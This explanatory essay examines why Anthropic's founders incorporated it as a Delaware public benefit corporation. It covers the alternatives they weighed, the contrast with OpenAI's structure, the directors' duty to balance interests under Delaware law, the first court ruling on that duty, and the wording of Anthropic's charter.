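# Why Anthropic Was Founded as a Public Benefit Corporation

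## The founders' choice of a company form and the reasons they gave

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, best known for its Claude models. Its full legal name is Anthropic, PBC. PBC stands for public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit that the directors must weigh alongside stockholders' financial interests. Anthropic took this form in 2021, when it was a small research group with no product, and still had it when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026.

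Anthropic's seven founders all came from OpenAI, the laboratory behind the language model GPT-3. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said in a podcast interview, Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), that the seven left together at the beginning of 2021. Because of the pandemic, she said, they met in back yards, masked and six feet apart. Her brother Dario Amodei is the chief executive. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before it offers shares to the public, also refers to the two Amodeis and "five other co-founders."

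Accounts of the founding date differ. The only exact date comes from a commercial database entry, Zawya's *ANTHROPIC PBC*, which lists the incorporation under 26 January 2021. The cover of the registration statement names Delaware as the state of incorporation but gives no date. The January date fits "the beginning of 2021", the phrase used both by Daniela Amodei and by Anthropic when it announced its second investment round. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, puts the founding in May 2021, but that is when the company announced itself. Accounts of the departures from OpenAI also differ slightly. TIME reported that the founders left in 2021, while Contrary Research, an investment firm's research site, says Dario Amodei left in December 2020 and 14 other researchers followed. That count includes early employees as well as founders, as does the figure of about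 12 other OpenAI alumni in Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* (2021).

### Whom a board answers to

Founders create a corporation by filing a charter with a state, which for Anthropic was Delaware. The charter, formally called the certificate of incorporation, sets the company's purpose, its classes of shares and the voting rights of each class. Stockholders, who own the shares, elect a board of directors, which chooses the chief executive and oversees the managers. Directors owe the corporation and its stockholders a fiduciary duty, a legal duty of loyalty and care, and stockholders can sue them for breaching it.

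In a 2023 post on its governance, Anthropic pointed out that directors have strong incentives to favor stockholders' financial interests. Only stockholders can elect, remove and sue directors, and companies often pay directors partly in stock. Lawyers disagree about whether the directors of an ordinary corporation may put customers or the public ahead of stockholders. Anthropic took no position on that question, but said the incentives exist whichever side is right.

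The pressure on directors to put shareholders' financial interests first was at its strongest in Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter. Musk offered far more than the directors' advisers thought the company was worth. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis says that refusing such an offer would have breached the directors' fiduciary duties, even if they had thought Musk the wrong person to run a public forum.

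For a start-up, "the stockholders" usually means a few investment firms. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how venture capital firms normally invest in exchange for board seats and preferred shares, which carry extra rights. Together the firms often end up with most of the votes, which lets them hire and fire managers, approve budgets and steer the company towards a sale. At NetScaler, one of the paper's examples, a single venture firm came to own 60% and the founder kept 3%. Anyone founding an expensive AI company in 2021 could expect to negotiate with investors used to terms like these.

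### The forms the founders considered

Daniela Amodei said in a talk at Stanford that the founders had considered whether to be a nonprofit, a limited liability company (LLC), an ordinary corporation or a PBC (*Corporate Structure for Ethical AI*, Stanford eCorner, February 2024).

The law requires a nonprofit to put its mission first. A nonprofit has no owners, so it can't sell shares to investors or give them to staff, and it relies on donations, grants, loans and whatever it earns. This was a serious obstacle for the founders, who planned to study safety on very large models, partly because some behaviour only appears at scale. Dario Amodei gave arithmetic as an example in 2022, saying that a model with five billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) always fails to add two three-digit numbers, while a model with a hundred billion gets the answer right 70 or 80% of the time.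 A laboratory has to pay for the larger model to study a jump like that. Anthropic raised $124 million in its first investment round and $580 million in its second, money that a new nonprofit would have had to raise mostly from donors.

An LLC runs on a private contract among its members. Delaware lets them write almost any terms they like, and even remove fiduciary duties, so they could place a mission above profit. They can also sell stakes to investors and share profits with staff. But each arrangement must be custom-made. Venture funds generally prefer stock in a corporation, and the usual employee stock options do not work in an LLC.

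An ordinary corporation (a "C corporation", after a part of the US tax code) has the opposite problem. It can routinely sell shares and grant options, using documents that investors' lawyers know, but its directors answer to stockholders in all the ways just described.

A PBC keeps the corporation's shares, options and elected board, but changes what the directors must take into account. That is why Daniela Amodei could call it "a normal company" that also has a social mission. She did not say what was wrong with each alternative, so the reasons for rejecting them are partly inference. She wanted to issue equity, which would explain rejecting a nonprofit, and she wanted some protection from stockholder suits, which would explain rejecting an ordinary corporation. Neither aim rules out an LLC, which could in principle have offered more protection than a PBC. The founders most likely passed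 over an LLC because investors and recruits were more familiar with corporations.

### OpenAI's capped-profit company

There was another model, which the founders knew from inside. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and in 2019 created a business underneath it, the capped-profit company. The nonprofit's board controlled the business, investors and employees could earn returns only up to a limit, and managers had to put the mission ahead of profit. OpenAI's directors had no fiduciary duty to increase profits for stockholders, as TIME explained in May 2024. Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's vice president for research and had written most of the document that OpenAI calls its charter. (That document is a public statement of principles, and has nothing to do with a certificate of incorporation.)

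On paper, OpenAI's capped-profit company was better insulated from investors than a PBC is. A PBC needs no nonprofit parent and sets no limit on returns, and its stockholders elect the board unless the charter provides otherwise. Waters and Kruppa (2021), in *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism*, reported that the split from OpenAI followed disagreements over its direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion. This popular explanation of Anthropic's founding is harder to apply to its legal form. If the founders had been concerned only about the influence of commercial money, a PBC would have been an odd choice, since it gave investors a more ordinary role than they had at OpenAI.

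The Amodeis' account in 2022 had a different emphasis. They said they had been pursuing a particular research bet inside a larger organisation, scaling models up while working on their safety, and wanted an organisation that made every strategic decision around that bet. The two accounts are compatible, but wanting their own company explains why they left OpenAI much better than it explains why they made the new company a PBC.

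OpenAI also completed the conversion of its business into a PBC in October 2025, after its late 2024 plans to overhaul its capped-profit structure drew public criticism and calls for the attorneys general of California and Delaware to step in, according to Fortune (2026). The change made it easier for OpenAI to raise capital and left Microsoft with a 27% stake worth about $135 billion, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI and Machine Learning*. The conversion suggests that the PBC suits a laboratory with very large capital needs, but it isn't evidence of what Anthropic's seven founders were thinking in January 2021.

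### What the founders said, and when

In 2021 there was little public explanation for the choice of the PBC form. Anthropic (2021) announced its Series A, the first large investment round, on 28 May without mentioning the form. In the announcement, Dario Amodei spoke of research advances, of deploying systems "in a way that benefits people" and of investors who supported the mission. The form was nonetheless in place that year. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) looked through charter documents that Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained from Delaware and reported that the earliest, from 2021, already contains a public benefit clause. The detailed reasons for the choice come from later years.

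The Amodeis gave a full explanation in March 2022, when the podcast host, Lucas Perry, asked what a PBC was. Daniela Amodei said the founders had done "quite a lot of research" into types of company, and she put flexibility first. Anthropic could concentrate on research, as it was then doing, and sell products later if it wished. This is a good reason to prefer a company with stockholders to a nonprofit, but an ordinary corporation has the same freedom, so it does little to favour a PBC. She herself said that the form had little bearing on decisions about products and revenue, apart from the protection it gave.

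That protection was her next reason. She said stockholders would find it harder to challenge Anthropic legally if it passed up profit for the sake of its mission. In her example, Anthropic trains a language model and judges it unsafe, perhaps because its outputs are toxic. Stockholders in an ordinary corporation might demand that the company turn the model into a product anyway, but a PBC could hold it back for more safety research and be "quite legally protected". When Perry asked whether the public good could outweigh the duty to stockholders without legal repercussions, she agreed, but added that she was not a lawyer. Her account was probably too strong, since Delaware's statute refers to balancing these interests.

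She also wanted investors and employees to know what they were joining. Anthropic could tell both groups from the start that if profit and public benefit ever conflicted, public benefit would come first. This reason depends less on the courts than the protection does, because someone who has bought shares or taken a job on that understanding has less cause to feel cheated when the company delays a product.

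In the same interview, Dario Amodei described legal forms as a way for founders to explain their intention, so that investors, staff and the outside world get what they expect. He thought this might be the most important part of the choice. He wanted to convey that Anthropic was a for-profit company that might well deploy products, and that it was working in a field more "fraught with market externalities" than making widgets or electric cars. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. He had in mind short-term and long-term externalities concerning alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), policy and government.

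Anthropic explained that remark in its 2023 post. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over price and terms, but the general public has no contract with it and cannot charge it for harms such as factory pollution or the risk that banks pose to the financial system. The larger these externalities are, the less reason there is to expect a board that answers only to stockholders to serve everyone else. Anthropic expected AI's externalities to be unprecedentedly large and thought that laws and social norms had not caught up with the technology. A PBC's directors are at least allowed to consider such effects when deciding whether to release a system.

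Anthropic's outside lawyers added a commercial reason in October 2023. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023) wrote that the founders saw safety and profit as going together, because the company could lead on safety only if it also led in technical development and commercialisation. By their account, it therefore needed a legal design that committed it to safety and still let investors make money, and the PBC form was the "first step". But the lawyers were describing their own client's motives, after Anthropic had become a commercial business. In May 2021 Dario Amodei had said that the company expected to concentrate on research in the immediate term, and in March 2022 his sister still spoke of revenue as something for "down the road". The need for capital does date from the start. Anthropic said in its 2021 announcement that the money was for "computationally-intensive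 research", and investors who provide money on that scale generally want shares. The stronger claim, that leadership on safety requires commercial leadership, is not in the announcement, and it would be risky to treat it as a founding reason on the lawyers' word alone.

### Reasons given after OpenAI's board crisis

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Fan and Nguyen recount that within three days nearly 670 of the company's 700 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. By 22 November Altman was back with a new board. The directors had the legal power to remove him, but they could not keep him out when staff and investors objected. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, spent that Thanksgiving weekend assuring concerned investors and clients that the same could not happen at Anthropic.

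From then on, when people at Anthropic explained its structure, they were also explaining why it differed from OpenAI's. At Stanford three months after the crisis, Daniela Amodei was asked what the company owed its investors. She called the question "very timely" and said that Anthropic had become a PBC for exactly this reason. In May 2024, Dario Amodei told TIME that markets handle many things well, but not AI models developing autonomy, national security, or the chance that AI would "break or bend the economy" in new ways. He had wanted a company equipped for that whole range. TIME also reported that the founders had knowingly ignored the standard venture capital advice to innovate on the product and leave the structure of the business alone. Israel gave the practical example of a laboratory that earns more the sooner it releases its best model, but whose safety researchers grow more confident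 the longer they can test it.

Most of these reasons date back to at least March 2022, when the Amodeis gave them in public, twenty months before the crisis. Daniela Amodei's 2024 example of holding back a future "Claude 7" makes the same argument as her 2022 example of the unsafe language model. If anything, she was more careful in 2024, describing the company as only "somewhat" protected and the arrangement as "not perfect". Dario Amodei's discussion of market failures expands on the 2022 argument about externalities, and national security and economic disruption both appeared in the company's 2023 post. The Amodeis could have tidied up their reasons in the fourteen months between the founding and March 2022, but no public test of OpenAI's structure had yet given them a motive to do so.

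The list of rejected alternatives is less certain because it dates from 2024, but Daniela Amodei's mention in 2022 of "research" into company types makes it believable, and claiming to have considered an LLC is not self-serving. The contrast with OpenAI deserves more suspicion. Dario Amodei told TIME that watching the crisis there made him feel Anthropic's governance "was the right approach", with checks and balances that made such an event much less likely at Anthropic, but he made that judgement afterwards. When Perry asked the Amodeis in 2022 about their choice of form, neither mentioned OpenAI's structure. The founders had worked in the capped-profit company and may well have had private doubts about it. But in 2021 nobody had seen a nonprofit board try to dismiss the head of a company worth tens of billions of dollars, so that failure cannot have been why they rejected OpenAI's structure.

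Anthropic's descriptions of itself have also shifted. In a 2026 announcement about the economist Ben Bernanke, the company wrote that it "was created to balance commercial success with generating social and public good". That sentence emphasizes commercial success more than Dario Amodei's remarks in the May 2021 announcement did.

In its 2023 post, Anthropic wrote that it had not thought the PBC form sufficient, because the form permits directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them accountable to anyone for doing so. The Series A documents from 2021 support this account, since they already provided for a separate committee that would elect some of the directors.

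## What Delaware law requires and permits

Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013, eight years before Anthropic's founding. The rules for PBCs are in sections 361 to 368 of Title 8 of the Delaware Code, a subchapter titled *Public Benefit Corporations*. The rest of the state's corporate law applies to a PBC as it does to any other company. The legal protection that Daniela Amodei described in 2022 therefore depends on a few sentences, most of them in section 365.

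### The duty to balance

Section 365(a) requires the board to balance three interests in running the company: the stockholders' financial interest, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the specific public benefit named in the charter. The statute does not weight or rank them. For an AI company, the people affected could include some who have never used its products. Section 362 defines a public benefit broadly, as a good effect, or a reduction in bad effects, on people or interests other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders.

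Section 365(b) sets a lenient test for a court that reviews such a decision. Directors have met their duty if they were informed, had no conflicting personal interest, and didn't make a decision that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues), a note from Anthropic's outside law firm, Wilson Sonsini, reports that the first court to interpret that phrase took it to rule out only waste, roughly a company giving its assets away for nothing. A judge applying this test does not ask whether the directors struck a good balance. Section 365(c) adds that owning the company's shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest. Without that rule, a stockholder could argue that any director with stock was biased towards profit.

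Under Section 365(b), directors also don't owe a duty to someone outside the company merely because that person would gain from the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. People harmed by an AI system can still bring ordinary legal claims against the company, but they can't sue its directors for balancing competing interests badly.

### A finished model and a delayed release

Daniela Amodei's example of a model held back over safety doubts is a good test of how much protection the public benefit corporation form adds. Suppose the safety team asks for three more months of testing, which the finance team expects to cost $500 million in revenue. The board approves the delay, and a stockholder sues.

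In a suit against an ordinary Delaware corporation, the stockholder could start from the principle that the stockholders' best interest "must always, within legal limits, be the end". Judge Cook quoted this from earlier authority in the first PBC case, *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (2026). Directors may consider other groups only as a means to that end. The stockholder would argue that the board had spent $500 million of the owners' money on other people's safety.

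The directors would probably still win. Under the business judgment rule, Delaware judges presume that directors without a conflict of interest made an informed decision, in good faith, for the good of the company, and they don't second-guess that decision unless it had no rational business purpose. Here the board could easily argue that a dangerous model might drive away customers or provoke lawsuits, either of which could cost stockholders more than the loss of three months' revenue. Anthropic could make this argument especially easily today, because its biggest clients are businesses such as banks, insurers and drugmakers, and its appeal to them rests on trust and predictability, as Gadinis (2026) points out.

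An ordinary board runs a greater legal risk if its minutes record that the delay would leave stockholders worse off even in the long run, and that the board chose it anyway for the public's sake. In a 2010 case about the classified-advertising site Craigslist, a Delaware court struck down a takeover defence that the directors had justified as protecting the site's culture of community service, because they could not show how it would benefit stockholders. An ordinary board therefore has to present its caution as good business, which it usually can.

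In a PBC, the same minutes would do the directors little harm. The directors could write that the delay would cost stockholders money but that they judged the risk to the public more important, since section 365(a) requires them to weigh the two. The stockholder would have to attack how they made the decision, perhaps by alleging that the board never saw the $500 million estimate or that one director owned a stake in a competitor that stood to gain. A claim of waste would be nearly hopeless if the safety team had asked for the delay. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, by the Delaware corporate lawyers Greco and Guarnera (2026), advises boards to keep minutes showing that they considered each of the three interests. Directors could use such minutes to rebut many complaints.

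Greco and Guarnera also describe section 365(b) as effectively a statutory business judgment rule. If they are right, the PBC form makes only a modest difference to an everyday decision like this one. Either board would probably defeat the suit, but the PBC's directors could be open about their reasons.

Even PBC directors who lost such a lawsuit would probably not pay damages. Delaware lets a charter free directors from personal liability for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under section 365(c), a director's failure to balance the required interests does not count as disloyalty or bad faith for this purpose, as long as the director had no conflict of interest. Founders who want a stricter duty can write one into the charter.

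The test would also protect a board that made the opposite choice. If the directors studied the safety team's request, discussed the danger to the public and released the model anyway to earn the $500 million, they too would have made an informed decision without a conflict of interest.

### Who can sue, and with how many shares

Only stockholders can enforce the balancing duty, and section 367 requires them to hold a minimum stake. In a private company they need at least 2% of the outstanding shares, alone or together. In a company listed on a national exchange they need 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. In an ordinary Delaware corporation, a holder of one share can sue.

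In 2021 the 2% rule would have prevented an employee with a few shares from suing alone, but probably not a lead investor. The rule became much harder to meet as the company grew. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Two percent of that valuation is $19.3 billion, so an investor who joined only in that round would have needed to supply about 30% of the money to sue alone.

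The stock market listing removed most of this barrier. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each in November 2026, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). At that valuation, a 2% stake would be worth about $30 billion. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, together bought about $26 billion of non-voting shares alongside the offering, and even that would have been less than 2%. Stockholders now need only $2 million of shares, which is 24,097 shares at the offering price, so 241 small investors with 100 shares each could meet the requirement together. The shares must be worth $2 million on the day the stockholders file suit, so if the price halved, they would need twice as many.

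The older text, in the Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019), applied the threshold only to suits that stockholders bring on the corporation's behalf. The current text applies it to any action to enforce the balancing requirement. Stockholders suing on the corporation's behalf must also meet the general rules for such suits, including having owned shares at the time of the decision they object to.

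A stockholder doesn't have to want more profit to bring one of these suits under section 367. A safety campaigner who already held $2 million of Anthropic stock could sue over a premature release. This is the closest the statute comes to public enforcement, but the campaigner would face the same lenient test as any other stockholder who sued.

### Whether public benefit "would win"

In her 2022 interview with the Future of Life Institute, Daniela Amodei said that if profit and public benefit came into conflict, it was "legally in place that the latter one would win". This misstates Delaware law. The statute allows directors to put either the public or revenue first in a particular decision. Anthropic's 2026 registration statement more accurately describes the company as "required to balance" the three interests, without ranking them. Amodei's statement makes better sense as a promise about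 how the founders meant to run the company. Investors who relied on it were trusting the founders and whoever might later control the board.

Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME in 2024 that the form is "a flexibility, not a mandate". This slightly understates the duty, because under section 365(a) the board "shall" balance the interests. Directors who refused to consider the public would be breaking the law, but they decide how to balance the interests. Israel also said he knew of no way for the public to sue a board that neglected its mission. He was conceding a weakness in his own company's structure, and his reading is consistent with the statute.

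A state attorney general can take a nonprofit charity to court if it strays from its purpose. The eight PBC sections give no official a similar power. Anthropic admitted this lack of accountability in its 2023 governance post. In a typical PBC, stockholders can also replace directors who repeatedly disappoint them, without going to court. Anthropic's planned committee was meant to offset that pressure.

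Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test comes if public benefit becomes costly. Anthropic says this has already happened. According to the founders' letter in its 2026 prospectus, which Gadinis quotes, the company held back its most capable model until it had satisfactory safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". This closely resembles Daniela Amodei's example and is some evidence that the company used its latitude as the founders had said it would. It is weaker evidence that the company needed to be a PBC to do so, because an ordinary board could have defended the same delay as good business.

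### The first court ruling and the sale of a company

For most of the form's history, lawyers could only predict how a court would apply these provisions. Simmerman and colleagues note that no case law directly addressed PBCs between 2013 and July 2026. *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*, an alert from the law firm Weil, describes decisions on PBC directors' duties as scarce, although nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs have listed their shares or plan to soon. Daniela Amodei had no ruling to rely on when she described the legal protection in 2022 and 2024.

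The first case concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. The terms of its own debt required it to hold $17 million in cash by the end of January 2025, and it was running short. Two investment funds, which had lent it nearly $109 million and owned about a quarter of its stock, offered $20 million more if they could convert their existing loans into shares. The conversion would give them nearly 85% of the company. The final price was $2.25 a share, compared with $15.50 in a 2021 funding round. Holders of more than half the stock objected and asked for a vote. The company never held one, and a committee of three independent directors approved the deal after its financial adviser looked for alternatives. A group of stockholders then sued.

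When directors sell control of an ordinary corporation, a stricter rule applies, called *Revlon* after a 1986 case. They must seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders, and a judge examines whether they acted reasonably instead of presuming that they did. Cook held that PBC directors have no such duty to get the best price, because it would conflict with their duty to balance. Cook left open whether a judge might still examine how reasonable the balance was, because section 365(b) already protected the committee. As Greco and Guarnera explain, the stockholders had conceded that the committee's members were independent and complained only that the search for other offers was inadequate. They had not challenged how the committee weighed the other interests.

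Simmerman and colleagues conclude that informed, disinterested PBC boards should have "significant protection and flexibility". That is a fair reading of the decision, though it comes from a firm that advises PBCs. The decision is also narrower than it may look. Nobody claimed that MPower had neglected its students, so the court did not have to decide whether directors had given a public benefit too much or too little weight. The directors also used section 365(b) to defend a deal that gave control to two investment funds, so a board can benefit from the section's protection without serving its mission.

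The PBC form probably matters most in a takeover bid, when an ordinary board has the least freedom. An ordinary board can turn down a bid that it reasonably believes is too low. In the example that Gadinis gave Ortutay, Twitter's directors could not reject Musk's 2022 bid on that ground. If Twitter had been a PBC, they could have agreed that his price was excellent and still refused to sell to him. The form could therefore change the result in a case like Twitter's, whereas directors in the delayed-release example would probably win under either form.

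A 2025 amendment to Delaware's corporate law has narrowed the difference somewhat. Greco and Guarnera explain that, in both ordinary corporations and PBCs, it protects transactions that disinterested directors approve in good faith and without gross negligence. Cook wrote that the claim against MPower's committee would "almost certainly" have failed under that provision too. But the amendment is more obviously useful to a board that agrees to a sale than to one that refuses a high offer, so Gadinis's point largely holds.

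This freedom mattered most in Anthropic's first years, when it was a small laboratory with venture investors and a larger technology company could have bid for it. Anthropic's directors would have wanted to ask what the buyer planned to do with the models. Once the company listed in 2026, a special share gave the founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so a bidder could not win an ordinary stockholder vote without their support.

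## The public benefit written into the charter

Under Delaware law, each PBC names the public benefit that its directors must weigh. Anthropic states its public benefit in a single sentence in Article III of its charter. The earliest version, from 2021, committed the company to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" and gave the aim as "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Every later version up to 2024 gives the aim as "the long term benefit of humanity" and keeps the rest of the sentence the same.

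Anyone can buy a company's charter from the state. Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote the blog AI Lab Watch, obtained Anthropic's charter and its past versions in June 2024. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) focuses mainly on the rules for the Long-Term Benefit Trust and passes over the current public benefit clause as already known. Willison came across the older wording in February 2026 while looking for an Anthropic counterpart to the mission statements that OpenAI files with the US tax authority. He asked Claude, which found the online folder where Stein-Perlman had shared the documents.

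Willison does not date the change, but the order of the documents suggests when it happened. A Delaware company normally has to describe a new class of preferred shares in its charter before issuing them, so Anthropic would have filed a new version for its Series A, announced in May 2021. If the earliest document is the original certificate from January, the Series A version already had the new wording, and the change came with the Series A or in the few months before it. This inference gives no reason to think that investors asked for the change.

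### What the statute asks of the clause

Section 362 of the Delaware Code sets few requirements for a PBC's charter. The heading must state that the company is a PBC, and the statement of purpose must identify at least one "specific" public benefit. The section lists eleven kinds of benefit: artistic, charitable, cultural, economic, educational, environmental, literary, medical, religious, scientific and technological.

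Two of the three adjectives in Anthropic's first wording, "cultural" and "technological", are on that list, but "social" is not. Whoever drafted the clause may have borrowed the two words from the statute to make sure that it qualified, though the resemblance is the only evidence for this. Anthropic lost no legal protection by dropping them, because the list only gives examples. The new wording is also broader, since the first did not mention medical, scientific or economic benefits, all of which the company now claims for its models.

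The statute doesn't define how specific a benefit must be. Almost any good cause would count as a "long term benefit of humanity", so the specific part of Anthropic's clause is the activity of building AI.

Delaware also requires a PBC to tell investors that it is one, both on its stock certificates and in every notice of a stockholder meeting. If its name doesn't include the label, it must generally also tell each buyer of newly issued shares. Anthropic doesn't need to give that separate notice because its name is "Anthropic, PBC."

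### The clause phrase by phrase

"Responsibly" describes how the company should work but sets no standard, and the clause does not contain the word "safety". A board could read "responsibly" to include testing models before release, protecting them from theft, limiting misuse, or considering people whose jobs disappear. It could also read the word much more narrowly, and under Delaware's lenient test a court would probably accept either reading.

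"Develop" covers research and training. The clause does not mention selling or releasing models, so Anthropic could have remained a research laboratory without breaking its promise. "Maintain" is an odder word, which suggests keeping existing systems running, fixing their faults and watching for misuse. Anthropic sometimes leaves it out. Its July 2026 announcement of Ben Bernanke's appointment to the Trust gave the company's mission as "the responsible development of advanced AI" (Anthropic, 2026).

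The charter's purpose clause doesn't obviously cover giving money away. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (October 2026) committed 5% of the company's shares, subject to stockholder approval, to a fund that might make large donations to nonprofits or pay money directly to particular groups of people. The fund might address AI's effect on workers, for example. A payment to someone who has lost a job is not AI development, so the directors would do better to defend it by citing the interests of the people the company affects. The clause more easily covers Anthropic's internal work, which includes safety research, applied biomedical research and discounts on Claude for nonprofits and scientific institutions. The company says that all of this also has commercial value.

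"Advanced AI" has no definition, and what counts as advanced changes every year. A company still refining its 2021 models in 2026 would hardly be developing advanced AI. The phrase therefore gives Anthropic a reason to stay near the frontier, though it does not require the company to lead.

The charter sets no number of years for "long term". Directors can use the phrase to justify giving up revenue now to avoid a danger later, but they could equally use it to justify releasing a model that was sure to put people out of work, on the grounds that faster growth or better medicine would matter more in the end. The first wording had no time horizon, and it used the word "improvement", which suggests that people end up better off than before. "Benefit" more naturally includes preventing a disaster, so the later wording better fits a company that worries about catastrophe.

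In slides for a July 2026 class, Gadinis (2026) observed that the corporate form distributes authority over AI safety decisions while "leaving the answers to be supplied elsewhere". Anthropic's founders could have put some of those answers into the charter's public benefit clause, but they left nearly all of them to the board.

### Whether the clause would let Anthropic stop

A clause that names building AI as the public benefit would be awkward if the directors concluded that nobody should build more powerful models for now. A stockholder could argue that directors who ended development had abandoned the benefit they were supposed to promote. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) notes that the company's own registration statement warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", so the possibility is not far-fetched.

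The directors could reasonably reply that the clause covers only responsible development that benefits humanity in the long term, so if they believed no such development was possible, continuing would not promote the benefit either. They could stop training new models but keep existing ones running, which is a fair reading of "maintain". They must also consider everyone the company materially affects, and an existential risk affects everyone alive. A pause would almost certainly survive a lawsuit. A permanent halt that wiped out most of the stockholders' investment would be harder to defend, but the directors would probably still win.

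So the clause allows Anthropic to stop but doesn't encourage the directors to do so. The founders could instead have promised to reduce the risks of advanced AI. Delaware law would have allowed this, because it defines a public benefit to include reducing harm. Stopping would then have been a straightforward way to keep the promise.

After a close reading of the registration statement, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company but would take other steps to slow down only if the whole industry did. Mowshowitz also reported that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails.

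### Other versions of the mission

Elsewhere Anthropic usually describes its mission as a safe outcome for the world. In the registration statement, as quoted by Ortutay, the company says it strives to "help bring humanity safely into an era" of transformative AI, meaning AI with enormous influence over human affairs. Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* refers to "safely guiding the world through a technological revolution". A company could pursue either aim without building any AI, but it would have to build AI to fulfil the charter's clause.

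Drake Thomas, who paid Delaware $60 for a copy of the March 2025 charter, liked its wording less than some of Anthropic's other versions, such as "Ensure the world safely makes the transition through transformative AI". Thomas thought the charter's version was probably the most legally binding, which is sound because the directors' duty refers to the benefit identified in the charter, not to anything on a website. Thomas didn't expect the difference in wording to matter much. That is probably right for everyday decisions, where directors have so much latitude that either wording would do, but the difference would matter more if they were ever deciding whether to stop.

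### Measuring the benefit

Section 366 requires a PBC to report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must contain:

- the objectives the board has set
- the standards the board has adopted to measure progress
- objective facts, based on those standards, about how well the company has met the objectives
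- an assessment of its success

The board therefore chooses the goals and the measures, and no outsider has to check the result. The company has to give the statement only to its stockholders. Founders can use the charter or bylaws to require more frequent statements, publication or third-party certification. A company incorporated in January 2021 would have had to give its stockholders at least two statements by 2026.

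In 2026 Anthropic published its *Public Benefit Report* and promised a new one every year. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei writes that it sets out how the company defines success against its charter, and that she wouldn't expect anyone to take its progress "on faith". The report assesses progress under five headings and ends with a commentary from the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its layout is close to what section 366 requires, so it may also serve as the statutory statement. Anthropic went further than Delaware requires by making the report public.

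The five headings, which Anthropic calls pillars, specify much of what the clause leaves open. The aims are to solve the technical problems of AI safety, make safe practice universal and back it with law, strengthen democracy and global stability, expand prosperity, and share AI's benefits with everyone. Some of these are debatable interpretations of the charter. For example, the clause refers to humanity, but under the third pillar Anthropic wants democracies to "hold the lead in AI", which many people in China would not see as a benefit to them.

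The achievements in Amodei's foreword are more modest than the pillars. With Claude's help, the World Health Organization's Africa office now produces its report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour instead of up to a day. Security teams used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. Both achievements are useful and easy to count, but they are little evidence of whether the technical problems of AI safety are any closer to a solution.

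Cornell professor Sarah Kreps doubts that people inside the industry are well placed to judge public benefit. She told Ortutay that Silicon Valley has "echo chambers" in which people really believe their work is for the good of humanity, and that someone in that world might not ask the right questions or understand how to measure public benefit. Her objection applies to section 366, under which a company's own board picks the measures. Ortutay adds that public benefit is likely to be much harder to measure than profit, especially for AI companies, whose leaders present AI as the answer to many of humanity's problems.

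In its registration statement, Anthropic relies on independent people to judge the balance. According to Anthropic, the Trust's members have no financial interest in the company and bring expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The filing says they are independent enough "to ensure we are striking this balance appropriately". In October 2026 the four trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. That mix answers part of Kreps's objection, because it is not a Silicon Valley echo chamber, but it doesn't settle what the trustees should measure. Gadinis told Ortutay that the stock listing might do as much as the company's formal structure, because investors will ask questions and Anthropic will want to earn their trust by answering. That is plausible,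 though most investors will presumably ask about profit first.

### Changing the clause or leaving the form

Delaware used to make a PBC's commitment hard to undo by requiring a two-thirds vote to change or delete its public benefit clause. The rule was in section 363 of the Delaware Code (2017 edition), and a 2021 guide from the Association of American Law Schools has an appendix on when the section required such a vote. The state's lawmakers removed this requirement in 2020, and section 363 now deals only with mergers involving certain nonprofits.

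Since then, the ordinary rule for charter amendments has applied. The board proposes an amendment, and it passes if holders of a majority of the voting shares approve. A PBC can become an ordinary corporation in the same way, by deleting the public benefit clause and the PBC label from its charter. An ordinary corporation can also become a PBC, as the listed software company Veeva Systems did in 2021.

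Anthropic incorporated after the change, so the two-thirds rule never protected its public benefit clause. It could have written a similar rule into its own charter, and it did set special thresholds for amendments that affect the Trust. As AI Lab Watch described the 2024 charter, those thresholds cover the provisions on the Trust's shares and on amendments, but not Article III. Stein-Perlman was not a corporate lawyer and warned that he might have missed something. If he read the charter correctly, it protected the Trust's power to choose directors much better than it protected the company's public benefit purpose.

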